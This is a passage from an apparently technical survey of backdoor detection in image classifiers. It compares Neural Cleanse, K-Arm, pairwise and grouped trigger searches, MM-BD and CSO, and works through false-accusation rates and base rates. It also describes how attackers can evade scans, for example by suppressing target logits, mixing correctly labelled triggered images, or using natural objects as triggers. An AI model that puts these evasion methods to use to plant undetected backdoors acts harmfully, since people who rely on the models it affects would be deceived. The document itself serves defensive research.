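Xiang, Miller and Kesidis accuse a class if the ET of the other class's images exceeds one half, and they use the same threshold for every task. To see where it comes from, let $P_{\mathrm{MT}}$ be the probability that the perturbations transfer both ways between $X$ and $Y$, and $P_{\mathrm{NT}}$ the probability that they transfer neither way. In all remaining cases they transfer one way only. The two images are interchangeable, so half of those cases run from $X$ to $Y$. Therefore

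$$\mathrm{ET} = P_{\mathrm{MT}} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - P_{\mathrm{MT}} - P_{\mathrm{NT}}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(P_{\mathrm{MT}} - P_{\mathrm{NT}}).$$

ET exceeds one half exactly when transfer both ways is more common than transfer neither way.

The equation always holds, but it doesn't guarantee that clean models stay below one half. A clean model with a perfectly straight boundary between the classes would score exactly one half. Every smallest perturbation would point in the same direction, and the one for $X$ would work on $Y$ only if $Y$ lay closer to the boundary, which happens half the time. The method relies on real networks having curved boundaries, where different images need different perturbations.

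To check this, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis used 50 pairs of images for each of six clean models. For most pairs, the smallest perturbation that worked on both images was larger than the one either image needed by itself, so the individual perturbations probably didn't transfer.

They then tested the threshold on two-class tasks made from six image collections, using 20 clean images per class. The smallest perturbation can be hard to find, so they repeated the search for each image from random starting points until four runs in a row produced perturbations that transferred to no new images. They used one search for faint patterns added to the image and another for patches. Both classes were targets in most of the backdoored models, and a detection counted only if the method found every target.

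| Search | Backdoored models fully identified | Clean models accused |
|---|---|---|
| Added patterns | 136 of 145 | 0 of 145 |
| Patches | 103 of 105 | 14 of 145 |

A defender who doesn't know the type of trigger would run both searches and flag the model if either one found something. This would wrongly flag 14 of these clean models, or just under 10%. That is a good result for a task on which an outlier test can't work, although the fixed threshold suits one search better than the other.

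The method extends to more classes by treating all the classes except the candidate as one class. Since it never compares candidates with one another, extra targets don't make each other harder to detect. The highest ET ranged from 0.65 to 0.99 in nine models with one, two or three targets, and was at most 0.27 in three clean models. Every candidate is another chance for a clean class's ET to exceed one half, though, and three clean models are too few to show how often that happens with a hundred classes.

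Merging the classes also makes it harder to find backdoors with few source classes. The attackers in this test had poisoned images from every class except the target. If a trigger works on only one of the nine other classes in CIFAR-10, two images drawn at random from the merged class both belong to that source class about 1% of the time, so the trigger raises ET by about 0.01. If nothing else transfers, a trigger has to work on at least seven of the nine classes to push ET above one half.

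## How are many classes, or pairs of classes, scanned?

Neural Cleanse runs one search per class, so its running time grows with the number of classes. On the YouTube Face model, which distinguishes 1,283 people, each search took Wang and colleagues an average of 14.6 seconds on one graphics processor, or 5.2 hours in all. For the Trojan face models, with 2,622 classes and a much bigger network, a full scan can take up to 17 days, or about nine minutes per class.

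### Stopping most searches early

Most of that time goes into refining triggers that are roughly right after a few steps. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a faster scan on YouTube Face. It starts the search for every class and, after each step, lists the 100 classes with the smallest triggers. Once each list has shared more than 50 classes with the previous one for ten steps in a row, the scan drops every class outside the latest list and runs the full search on the 100 that remain.

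The leading classes all have small triggers, so they aren't a sample of normal trigger sizes. The scan therefore also runs the full search on 100 classes picked at random and estimates the spread of trigger sizes from them.

The short searches took 35 minutes and the 200 full ones took 44, for a total of 1.3 hours. The scan found the right class, with an anomaly index of 3.92 compared with 3.91 in the full scan. Wang and colleagues don't explain why it flagged only 9 wrong labels instead of the full scan's 23. The random sample may have given a slightly different spread, or some of the 23 classes may have dropped out before the full search. The second would be worrying, because a target class could drop out the same way.

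A scan that drops classes early to save time can drop the target. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a TrojAI competition model with 14 classes and a time limit that allowed full searches for only five. After ten steps, the target's trigger was still much larger than most of the others, so the scan discarded the target. Over the competition's first four rounds, scans with this kind of early selection correctly classified only 58% of models as clean or backdoored.

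### K-Arm: returning to classes that started badly

K-Arm takes its name from the multi-armed bandit, a problem about a gambler with a row of slot machines whose payouts are unknown. The gambler has to divide the money between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might turn out better. In K-Arm, each arm is a trigger search. A model with 23 classes has 23 arms for all-to-one backdoors and 506 for pairs of classes. (The K in the name counts arms, not classes.)

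A turn on an arm continues its search until it finds a smaller trigger that still redirects at least 99% of the images, or gives up after ten passes. Every arm first gets two turns. After that, the scan hands out turns one at a time. With probability 0.3 it picks an arm at random, and otherwise it picks the arm with the highest score,

$$A = \frac{|m_{\text{first}}| - |m_{\text{now}}|}{\text{time spent}} + \frac{10^5}{|m_{\text{now}}|},$$

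where $m_{\text{first}}$ is the first mask that worked and $m_{\text{now}}$ is the current one. The first term rewards triggers that are shrinking quickly, and the second rewards triggers that are already small. (The paper prints the first difference the other way round, which would reward slow progress. Its explanation of the formula shows that this is a slip.)

The trigger for a clean class often shrinks at first and then stops. The target's trigger may start out large but keep shrinking, so the target gets more turns as the other searches stall. Shen and colleagues tracked trigger sizes in 100 backdoored models from each of the four rounds. The target had the smallest trigger in only 60% to 70% of the models after the first two turns, and in about 90% by the end, so choosing the class with the smallest trigger would still have been wrong for about 10% of them.

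K-Arm flags a model if the smallest trigger is below a fixed size, 300 for the TrojAI models and 350 for models trained on ImageNet, rather than using an outlier test. A fixed threshold suits a scan that leaves most searches unfinished, since the trigger sizes from those searches aren't comparable. Shen and colleagues could compare settings on 40 models because they knew which ones were backdoored, but a defender with a new kind of model would need some other way to choose the threshold.

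Giving every arm two turns still takes a lot of computation when there are many arms, so K-Arm can screen them first. It runs the clean images through the model and keeps a class only if its logit is in the top quarter on at least 65% of them. It keeps a pair only if the target's logit is in the top quarter on at least 90% of the source class's images. The idea is that training on stamped images also makes the network associate the target with whatever else those images show, so the target's logit tends to be high even without the trigger.

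On ImageNet this cut the number of candidate classes from 1,000 to 20. Shen and colleagues tested seven ImageNet models with all-to-one backdoors and seven clean ones. The average scan time fell from over five hours to under four minutes, and K-Arm classified all 14 correctly. Neural Cleanse took about 61 hours per model and classified 71% correctly.

The table gives averages for rounds 2 to 4 of the TrojAI competition, using clean models and those with polygon triggers.

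| Scan | Models classified correctly | Time per model |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57% | 8.9 hours |
| Neural Cleanse with early selection | 55% | 58 minutes |
| K-Arm | 79% | 30 minutes |
| K-Arm with screening | 78% | 2.3 minutes |
| K-Arm with screening and symmetry check | 89% | 4.6 minutes |

The symmetry check searches for a trigger in both directions between two classes. If the classes look alike, a small change to an image of either one should make the classifier predict the other, whereas a planted trigger should make this easy in only one direction.

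K-Arm is more accurate than an exhaustive scan, partly because it spends less time searching clean classes. Shen and colleagues explain that, with enough time, the search also finds small triggers for clean classes, which cause false positives.

An attacker can also interfere with the screening. Shen and colleagues added a penalty during training that kept the target class's logit low on clean images. With a strong penalty, K-Arm's detection rate fell from 100% to 40%, but the model's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.5%, which a customer would probably notice.

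### One search for all classes

Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, avoid the loop over classes altogether. An all-to-one trigger makes the model give nearly the same output for every image. Their method searches for a patch with that effect, without specifying what the output should be:

$$\min_{\Delta,\,\alpha}\; \sum_{j \ne k} \big\| f(x'_j) - f(x'_k) \big\|_2 + \lambda\,|\alpha|.$$

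Here $x'_j$ and $x'_k$ are two stamped images, $f$ returns the probabilities of all the classes, $\Delta$ is the patch's pattern and $\alpha$ is its opacity at each pixel. The defender sets a maximum size for the patch. If the search succeeds, the classifier assigns all the stamped images to one class, which is the suspected target.

To decide whether it has succeeded, the method computes the entropy of the model's answers,

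$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of stamped images that the model assigns to class $i$. The entropy is 0 if every image gets the same label. With 43 classes, it is 5.43 if the labels are spread evenly.

This score has a natural threshold. If a trigger works on at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the images, the entropy is highest when the remaining images are spread evenly over the other $K-1$ classes, so

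$$H \le -(1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta) - \delta \log_2\frac{\delta}{K-1}.$$

For a trigger that works 99% of the time, the limit is 0.135 with 43 classes and 0.113 with 10. Harikumar and colleagues used these limits as their thresholds.

The experiments used 50 clean and 50 backdoored models trained on traffic signs, and the same numbers trained on CIFAR-10. The triggers were small squares of random colours that worked anywhere in the image. No backdoored model had an entropy above 0.011, and no clean model had one below 2.55, so the method classified all 200 correctly, and any threshold between those values would have done the same. Neural Cleanse also flagged every backdoored model, but the accuracy scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 47 of the 50 clean traffic-sign models.

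Scanning ten traffic-sign models took about two hours, compared with more than nine for Neural Cleanse. The speedup is much less than 43-fold, so the single search must take several times as long as a search for one class. The speedup should be greater in models with more classes.

The method relies on a trigger that makes the model assign the same label to inputs from every class. A one-to-one trigger changes the predicted labels for only one class and leaves the rest as varied as before. An all-to-all trigger that turns each digit into the next one only relabels the classes, so with equal numbers of each digit, the entropy of the predicted labels stays at its maximum.

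### Why one source class is easy to miss

A class-by-class scan like Neural Cleanse has a similar problem. If a traffic-sign model has a one-to-one backdoor, the planted trigger is sure to work on only one of the 42 non-target classes, or 2.4% of their images if the classes are equally common. The search has to get the model to assign nearly all the other images to the target class without using the backdoor, so it may need as large a mask for the target as for any other class.

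Xiang and colleagues measured the effect on the CIFAR-10 models described earlier, 25 for each of three attacks and 25 clean. One trigger altered four pixels and the other was a faint chessboard over the whole image. They compared Neural Cleanse with their own method, which searches each pair of classes separately. A detection counted only if the method identified the true target class and, for their own method, a true source class as well.

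| Models | Pairwise search | Neural Cleanse, L1 | Neural Cleanse, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pixels, one source class | 23 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
| Chessboard, one source class | 23 of 25 | 4 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Chessboard, nine source classes | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Clean models accused | 0 of 25 | 4 of 25 | 7 of 25 |

The two chessboard rows make the comparison convincing because both use the same kind of trigger. Neural Cleanse found the target every time when the trigger worked on all nine source classes, so a mask's poor fit to a faint chessboard doesn't explain its failures on single-source attacks. Lowering its threshold wouldn't have helped much with those attacks, because the anomaly indices of backdoored and clean models overlapped.

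Neural Cleanse may have found some of the single-source targets because of collateral damage, in which a trigger also works on classes that the attacker didn't poison. Xiang and colleagues added the triggers to images from such classes, and for many of the classes, the classifier assigned a high proportion of the images to the target class. An attacker could reduce collateral damage by including images from the other classes in the training data with the trigger added and their correct labels kept.

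### What it costs to search pairs

With $K$ classes, scanning every ordered pair takes $K(K-1)$ searches. That is 90 searches for 10 classes, 1,806 for 43, and 1,644,806 for the 1,283 people in YouTube Face. At 14.6 seconds per search, the YouTube Face scan would take about nine months.

The difference in computation is smaller than the difference in the number of searches, though, because each pairwise search needs images from only one class. Xiang and colleagues note that with $N$ clean images per class, Neural Cleanse runs $K$ searches on $(K-1)N$ images each, while their method runs $K(K-1)$ searches on $N$ images each. If all the searches need the same number of steps, the total work is equal. On CIFAR-10 the pairwise scan was faster, taking 698 seconds against 912 for Neural Cleanse, probably because a trigger for one source class is easier to find than one for nine.

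Despite this calculation, scanning every pair is still slow for models with very many classes. A defender scanning class by class can use a small sample of images from all the classes together, but a pairwise scan has to start a search for every pair. Shen and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on all the pairs in ImageNet models, and one model took two weeks. K-Arm with screening and the symmetry check took a little over an hour per model, and correctly classified six models with one-to-one backdoors and seven clean ones.

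Wang and colleagues also searched pairs of classes and found a one-to-one backdoor in a digit classifier. They suggested, but didn't test, a divide-and-conquer method that could reduce the extra computation from a factor of $K$ to a factor of $\log K$. Such a method would presumably begin with large groups of source classes, where a single source class could go unnoticed for the same reason it does in Neural Cleanse.

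### The smallest perturbation for each pair

The pairwise method of Xiang and colleagues, which later papers call PT-RED, has no mask. It adds the same perturbation $v$ to every clean image of source class $s$ and increases the average probability of target class $t$ by gradient descent on

$$J_{st}(v) = -\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x \in D_s} p\big(t \mid [x+v]_c\big),$$

where $D_s$ contains the clean images of class $s$ and $[\cdot]_c$ keeps the pixel values within their valid range.

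The formula has no penalty for the perturbation's size. The search starts with $v = 0$, and the perturbation tends to grow with each step until it moves 80% of the images to $t$, when the search stops. This doesn't guarantee the smallest possible perturbation, but it avoids having to choose a weight like $\lambda$, and the test only needs the perturbations for planted pairs to be much smaller than those for clean pairs. The defender then applies the p-value described earlier to the sizes for all the pairs.

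The stopping point has little effect on detection. When Xiang and colleagues varied it from 40% to 90% on the models with the four-pixel trigger, the detection rate never fell below 80%. The method also needs few images. Ten per class were enough to detect more than 80% of those backdoors, and the rate levelled off above 25 per class.

The search can detect a backdoor even when the trigger is as large as an ordinary perturbation. In another 25 models, Xiang and colleagues strengthened the chessboard to an L2 norm of 1.2, close to the average of 1.24 for clean pairs. The search still found chessboards with a norm of about 0.10 and detected all 25 backdoors, because the networks had learned to respond to a much fainter version of the trigger than the one in their training data.

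When the method identified the wrong source class, the trigger still caused the classifier to assign more than 88% of that class's images to the target class. For the single-source chessboard, every version of the method identified the correct target class in all 25 models. The defender can therefore rely more on the method's identification of the target class than on its identification of the source class.

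For patches, Xiang and colleagues search for a perturbation of the features after the network's first convolutional layer, because searching for something to add to the image doesn't work when a patch replaces part of it. On the original three attacks, this version found 22, 25 and 25 of the backdoors and flagged no clean models. It also detected a chessboard trigger that multiplied pixel values by 1.02 instead of adding to them.

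### All-to-all attacks seen as pairs

An all-to-all attack leaves no clean classes for comparison, but a scan can compare pairs of classes instead. With ten classes, the attack plants a backdoor in only 10 of the 90 ordered pairs, so the other 80 can serve as a clean baseline.

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023) used this approach on CIFAR-10 in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*. Their main aim was to repair models, but they first had to find the planted pairs. They ran the Neural Cleanse search on each pair for patches, and the search of Xiang and colleagues for fainter triggers. Like Xiang and colleagues, they used the reciprocal of each trigger's size, but they measured each pair's distance from the median in units of the MAD. They flagged pairs above 7, equivalent to an anomaly index of 4.7 with the usual factor of 1.4826.

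The experiments covered six kinds of trigger, each in an all-to-one and an all-to-all attack. In histograms of the scores, the backdoored class pairs were well separated from the clean ones in nine of the twelve cases. The exceptions were the all-to-all attack with a patch trigger and both attacks with a warping trigger.

In the patch attack, the scan correctly flagged class 0 (aeroplanes) as a source class for class 1 (cars), but it also wrongly flagged class 8 (ships). The trigger found for 0→1 had a size of 3.02, and the one for 8→1 had a size of 7.95.

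Li and colleagues searched for one trigger that would turn both aeroplanes and ships into cars. If the attacker had planted both pairs with the same patch, a small trigger should have worked for both. The smallest they found was size 27.18, much larger than the trigger for either pair alone. They concluded that only one pair was genuine and kept 0→1 because its trigger was smaller. They were right in this case, but the joint search only shows that the two pairs don't share a small trigger. Choosing the pair with the smaller trigger assumes that a planted trigger is smaller than a naturally occurring one.

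For the warp attacks, the threshold of 7 didn't separate the planted pairs from the clean ones, probably because clean pairs also looked easy. An added perturbation can't reproduce a warp, so the planted pairs lose some of their advantage. In the all-to-one case, Li and colleagues also had to warp 900 training images per source class, compared with 100 for the other triggers, which may have made clean classes easier to confuse as well.

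### Grouping pairs by a shared trigger

An attacker can also choose an arbitrary set of pairs, for example making the classifier label cats as dogs, dogs as frogs and ships as cars, while leaving the other classes alone. The defender doesn't know how many pairs or targets to look for. UMD, by Xiang, Xiong and Li, is designed for this case. Like the joint search for aeroplanes and ships, it relies on all the planted pairs sharing a trigger.

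UMD first finds a trigger for every pair of source and target classes, then tests how well each trigger transfers to other pairs. Suppose an attack makes the classifier label cats as dogs and ships as cars. If the trigger found for cats→dogs is close to the planted one, adding it to pictures of ships should make the classifier label them as cars. A trigger found for a clean pair is more likely to exploit some resemblance between those two classes, so there is no reason to expect it to produce the right target for another pair. UMD groups pairs whose triggers transfer well to one another, allowing each source class only one target.

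The method uses trigger size only after forming the group. It combines the trigger sizes of the whole group and tests whether the result is an outlier compared with the remaining pairs. A single clean pair with an unusually small trigger therefore affects the result less than in a test based only on the most extreme pair. Its trigger would also have to transfer to and from the rest of the group for the pair to be included.

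The transfer test takes much less compute than the searches. With ten classes, the defender has 90 triggers and can try each on images from all ten classes, which takes 900 batches of ordinary predictions and no optimisation. But UMD still needs a trigger for every pair, so it doesn't make a model with 1,283 classes any easier to scan. Grouping also works only if the planted pairs share a trigger. An attacker could break that assumption by using a different trigger for each target, and a one-to-one attack has no second pair to compare with unless collateral damage creates one.

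## How often is the right class named, and how often is a clean model accused?

A scan's success rate on backdoored models means little without its false accusation rate on clean ones, and many tests measure only the first.

### Naming the class when every model has a backdoor

The target label track of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge tested target naming on 1,000 test networks, none of them clean, split evenly between handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on digits and CIFAR-10, 2.3% on the 43 traffic sign classes and 1% on CIFAR-100, for an average of 5.8%.

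| Entrant or method | Target classes named correctly |
|---|---|
| HRI (winner) | 98.6% |
| PurdueRutgers | 96.2% |
| Exness | 95.5% |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.7% |
| ABS | 41.6% |
| MNTD | 28.6% |
| Random guessing | 5.8% |

The last three methods in the table are the organisers' baselines. MNTD trains a neural network to recognise backdoored networks by their outputs on chosen inputs, and Mazeika and colleagues adapted it to predict target classes.

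The organisers had modified the backdoors to be harder to detect than standard ones, so the baselines would probably do better against an ordinary attack. The winners' scores, however, overstate how well their methods would work outside the competition. The teams had 500 labelled networks made in the same way as the test set, and most winning teams used different approaches for different datasets and architectures. According to CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), the competition's official page, teams could also check their progress by submitting answers for a separate validation set five times a day from July to October, and then had five attempts at the test set.

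The baselines also show that forced choice is much easier than detection. ABS named the target about seven times as often as random guessing would. But on the challenge's detection track, which mixed clean and backdoored networks, it ranked a random backdoored network above a random clean one only 62.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) reports a more recent forced-choice comparison, using a method that needs no labelled networks. For each class, they train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, while keeping the model's own weights fixed. They expect the target class to need a smaller adapter, pointing in a direction closer to the existing weights, because the model has already learned a shortcut to that class. They name the class that best combines these two properties as the target.

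Arazzi and Nocera tested patch, blend and warp triggers on the same four datasets as the challenge, with 20% of the training images poisoned. Their method identified the target class in 86.7% of models, compared with 80.0% for MM-BD, 79.6% for K-Arm and 35.1% for Neural Cleanse. The lead over MM-BD is less certain than these figures suggest, because they chose their scoring rule after comparing several on the same 405 models, and their reported margins of error imply that each rival method was tested on only about 90 models.

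Results also differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. In traffic-sign models, MM-BD named every target for two of the architectures, half the targets for a third and none for the fourth. There were only about six models of each kind, but a difference between 100% and zero is unlikely to be due to chance.

The method did much worse when the attacker poisoned fewer images. At 1% poisoning on CIFAR-10, it named about three of the ten classes, and the target was among them 42% of the time, compared with 30% for three classes picked at random.

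### The same scans on clean models

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, ran a comparison closer to the defender's real job. They trained ten clean models per dataset and ten backdoored models per attack, with randomly chosen target classes. They ran every scan five times on each model from different random starting points, so each figure is based on 50 trials. A trial on a backdoored model counted as a success only if the scan flagged the model and named the right class.

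They also tested their own method, class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), which suppresses a class's intrinsic features while an existing scan computes that class's score. The table shows their results for all-to-one attacks on CIFAR-10. The "faint patch" is a small patch blended into the image at 20% opacity.

| Scan | Clean models accused | Patch | Faint patch | Warp | Clean-label | Reduced colours |
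|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 28% | 90% | 82% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| Neural Cleanse with CSO | 30% | 100% | 100% | 54% | 4% | 18% |
| PT-RED | 38% | 0% | 90% | 46% | 10% | 10% |
| UNICORN | 48% | 54% | 76% | 56% | 74% | 40% |
| BTI-DBF | 100% | 72% | 100% | 34% | 4% | 6% |
| MM-BD | 14% | 82% | 98% | 90% | 30% | 0% |
| MM-BD with CSO | 4% | 92% | 100% | 88% | 76% | 36% |

BTI-DBF flagged every clean model as backdoored in every trial (first column), so its good results on patches and faint patches don't make it a good detector. As published, it always selects the class that receives the most of its generated images, so it can never classify a model as clean. Yang and colleagues therefore added a threshold, and flagged a model only if the top class's share of those images exceeded one divided by the number of classes.

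That threshold hardly changes anything, because the largest of ten shares is always at least a tenth. The threshold also makes it hard to explain how BTI-DBF passed 68% of clean trials on another dataset, TinyImageNet. Under the strictest possible threshold, which required every generated image to land in one class, BTI-DBF accused 60% of the clean CIFAR-10 models and still all of the clean traffic-sign models, while its success rate on patches in CIFAR-10 fell to 12%. No threshold can separate clean models from backdoored ones when both produce the same extreme result.

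The false accusation rates changed a lot from one dataset to another. The TinyImageNet models here distinguish 40 classes.

| Scan | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 28% | 38% | 90% |
| Neural Cleanse with CSO | 30% | 26% | 72% |
| PT-RED | 38% | 58% | 0% |
| UNICORN | 48% | 54% | not run |
| BTI-DBF | 100% | 100% | 32% |
| MM-BD | 14% | 24% | 22% |
| MM-BD with CSO | 4% | 14% | 12% |

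Neural Cleanse passed only 10% of the clean TinyImageNet trials, yet it found the right class in every trial with a patch backdoor on that dataset, so the problem there is evidently the threshold rather than the search. Something about the models or the images must affect the false alarm rate more than the number of classes does. If trigger sizes followed a normal distribution, an index threshold of 2 would flag about 60% of clean models with 40 classes and 63% of those with 43, but Neural Cleanse flagged 90% and 38%, respectively.

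For Neural Cleanse, these rates broadly agree with those in the earlier *MM-BD* test. UNICORN and PT-RED did far worse here than in their inventors' own tests. UNICORN had wrongly flagged 1 of 20 clean models but now flagged 48% of the clean CIFAR-10 trials, and PT-RED went from 0 of 25 clean models to 38% of the trials, although Yang and colleagues used the published settings. A false positive rate measured on one set of clean models is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, even when both sets were trained on the same images.

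### When the attacker poisons as little as possible

Detection rates were also lower than in the original papers. On patch backdoors, UNICORN's rate was 54%, compared with 95% in its original paper, and BTI-DBF's was 72%, compared with 100%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the poisoning rate. The original tests poisoned 5% of the training images, while theirs used roughly the lowest rate that still gave a trigger that worked about 90% of the time. For the patch on CIFAR-10, that was 0.1%, or 50 of the 50,000 images, and the trigger still worked 99.9% of the time.

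To check the explanation, they raised the poisoning rate to 10% for four of the harder attacks and reran MM-BD with and without CSO. The table gives the success rates, with the original poisoning rate in brackets.

| Trigger | MM-BD, low rate | MM-BD, 10% | With CSO, low rate | With CSO, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp (5%) | 90% | 98% | 88% | 96% |
| Different for each image (5%) | 76% | 88% | 84% | 96% |
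| Clean-label (5%) | 30% | 78% | 76% | 100% |
| Reduced colours (1%) | 0% | 66% | 36% | 88% |

MM-BD relies on the network overfitting to the trigger, which is less likely when the network has seen fewer triggered images. In the last row, with 1% of images poisoned, the colour trigger worked 99.6% of the time and MM-BD never found it. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' own test on clean-label attacks, which had suggested that MM-BD mainly misses unreliable triggers. Evidently, a trigger can work almost every time without producing the unusually large margin that MM-BD looks for.

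Nearly all published success rates come from tests in which the attacker poisoned more images than necessary. A defender can't tell from the finished model how many images the attacker poisoned, so it is safer to rely on the lower rates.

### When the trigger leaves other classes alone

Yang and colleagues also tested a mixed-label attack, which reduces the collateral damage of a one-to-one backdoor by adding triggered images from the other classes with their correct labels.

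This made the target much harder to find. The table shows one-to-one attacks on CIFAR-10 with ordinary and mixed labelling. The first row is the share of triggered images from other classes that the classifier still assigned to the target class.

| | Patch | Patch, mixed | One pixel | One pixel, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral damage | 54% | 25% | 36% | 4% |
| Neural Cleanse | 94% | 48% | 78% | 10% |
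| PT-RED | 10% | 12% | 100% | 84% |
| MM-BD | 66% | 40% | 68% | 20% |
| MM-BD with CSO | 96% | 70% | 100% | 94% |

These results suggest that Neural Cleanse finds one-to-one backdoors largely through their collateral damage. When the single-pixel trigger stopped working on other classes, the scan's success rate fell from 78% to 10%. PT-RED, which searches each pair of classes separately, lost much less. (It did badly on both versions of the patch, probably because it searches for an additive trigger.)

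MM-BD never tests a trigger on images from other classes, so collateral damage can't explain its fall in the same way. More likely, the mixed labels train the network to raise the target's score only when the trigger appears together with features of the source class, so the trigger alone should produce a smaller margin.

The effect grew with the number of correctly labelled triggered images. For the patch, the success rate of MM-BD with CSO fell from 96% without any such images to 46% with three for every mislabelled one. The trigger still worked on 89% of source images, down from 92%, and clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

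Finding the target class was even harder in other architectures. On the mixed-label patch, MM-BD found no targets in VGG-16 networks or vision transformers, while CSO found 36% and 20% of them, respectively. On an attack designed to make triggered images look like clean ones inside the network, MM-BD again found none and CSO found 40%. CSO improved greatly on MM-BD, but even the best scan in the comparison missed most of these backdoors.

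### How much ten models can show

Some of the differences in these tables are too large to be due to chance, but many are not. For example, the 4% false accusation rate of MM-BD with CSO on CIFAR-10 is 2 trials out of 50. If the trials were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5% to 14%. But each model contributed five trials, so they aren't independent. If a model's five trials always gave the same result, there would be only ten independent observations. Even a scan that wrongly flagged 26% of such clean models would clear ten in a row about one time in twenty.

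If all five runs on each model had agreed, every percentage would be a multiple of ten. The 4% and Neural Cleanse's 28% are not, so in each case at least one clean model got different verdicts in different runs. Only the random starting point changed between runs, so a defender who scans a model once could get a verdict that a second run would reverse.

The false positive rate also depends on the settings. CSO adds a penalty to the scan to suppress the intrinsic features, and the penalty's weight controls how strongly they are suppressed. At the chosen weight of 400, the scan flagged 4% of the clean CIFAR-10 trials as backdoored, compared with 16% at a weight of 100 and 10% at 800. With one clean image per class instead of ten, it flagged 30%. Someone scanning a new kind of model does not have ten clean examples of it to check these settings on.

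The choice of clean models also matters. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) proposes a stricter comparison for Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, in which the clean reference models compute exactly the same function as the original model before the attack. A scan then can't rely on unrelated differences between two separately trained networks.

### Ordinary objects as triggers

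All the triggers so far are digital edits. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, used objects that already appear in photographs, such as jeans, a chair or a chain-link fence. They searched two public image collections for objects that often appear alongside others. They then gave the photographs containing the chosen object the target label, whatever else the photographs showed. (They call the results "natural backdoors", but somebody still has to plant them by changing the labels.)

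Neural Cleanse flagged the correct target label in 16% of the models trained on six such datasets, most of which had eight to ten classes. Picking a class at random would be right about 10% of the time, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because Neural Cleanse can flag several classes or none.

According to Wenger and colleagues, this happens because real objects don't behave as defenders assume triggers do. A pair of jeans differs in size, position and shape from one photograph to the next, so no fixed mask and pattern can reproduce it. The trigger was also less reliable than a digital one. In the models trained on one of the two collections, it worked on 68% of test images. Neural Cleanse keeps searching until its own trigger works on 99%, so even a perfect copy of the jeans would not meet that requirement.

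The attack lowered clean accuracy on that collection from 79% to 72%, which a customer might notice. But the attacker can trigger the backdoor just by wearing the jeans, without editing any images.

### Scores that leave out the class

The TrojAI programme tested scans on far more models than any of these studies, but it didn't score whether they named the right class. Reese and colleagues report only how well each team's trigger inversion separated backdoored models from clean ones, measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one.

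In the four image classification rounds from June 2020 to February 2021, the team led by Purdue University scored between 0.90 and 0.92. SRI International scored between 0.88 and 0.93 in the three of those rounds for which the report lists its results. It scored 0.86 in a round in 2022. Indiana University's team scored between 0.61 and 0.71.

A detector with an AUC of 0.91 can still wrongly flag many clean models. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that catches 90% of the backdoored models would also flag about 27% of the clean ones. This is close to Neural Cleanse's result on CIFAR-10 patches in Yang and colleagues' test. Limiting false accusations to 5% of clean models would lower the detection rate to about 60%.

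The programme also used cross-entropy to score the probability that each team assigned to a model being backdoored. Lower scores are better, and a team that answered "50%" every time would score 0.69. Purdue scored between 0.30 and 0.34. Indiana scored between 1.35 and 6.19, so its detector must have been very confident about many models that it got wrong. Its AUC was still better than chance, which shows that a scan's ranking of models can be somewhat informative even when its stated probabilities are unreliable.

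### What an accusation is worth

A defender who has just seen a scan flag a class wants to know how likely it is that the model has a backdoor. That depends on how common backdoors were among such models to begin with. If $\pi$ is the share of models that have one, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false accusation rate, the share of accusations that are true is

$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}.$$

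Nobody knows $\pi$ for the models that people download or buy. Suppose it is 1 in 100 and every attacker uses the patch from the CIFAR-10 test. Then 100 of 10,000 models have a backdoor and 9,900 don't. With a 90% detection rate and a 28% false positive rate, Neural Cleanse finds the target in 90 backdoored models and flags 2,772 clean ones, so only about 3% of its detections are correct. With rates of 92% and 4%, MM-BD with CSO finds the target in 92 backdoored models and flags 396 clean ones, so about 19% of its detections are correct.

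The two scans have nearly the same detection rate, so almost all of the difference comes from how often they flag clean models. On TinyImageNet, Neural Cleanse found every patch but also flagged 90% of clean trials, so a flag would raise the probability of a backdoor only from 1% to 1.1%.

Published tests usually contain about as many backdoored models as clean ones, which makes the scans' accusations look more reliable than they would be if backdoors were rarer. With an even split, 76% of Neural Cleanse's accusations would be true, and 96% of those from MM-BD with CSO. A defender with a specific reason to distrust a supplier might put the chance of a backdoor at around 10%, and the figures would then be 26% and 72%.

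If 1 model in 100 has a backdoor, a scan that detects 92% of backdoored models would need a false accusation rate below 0.93% for at least half of its accusations to be true. Showing that a rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean models with no false accusations, and no test in this section comes close to that for a scan that also has to name the class.

A defender could require two scans to agree before flagging a model. If the errors of Neural Cleanse and MM-BD with CSO were independent, both scans would flag a clean model about 1.1% of the time and catch a backdoored one about 83% of the time. About 43% of their joint flags would then be correct. But the errors are probably not independent, because both scans examine the same network, and a clean class that is unusually easy to reach may well cause a false alarm in both.

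## Why do clean models contain classes that look like targets?

A scan flags a class when images are unusually easy to push into it. A planted backdoor makes a class easy to reach, but so do ordinary properties of neural networks and their training images. Clean models have many natural triggers, which are small patterns that redirect images to a class even though nobody planted them.

### Dominant labels

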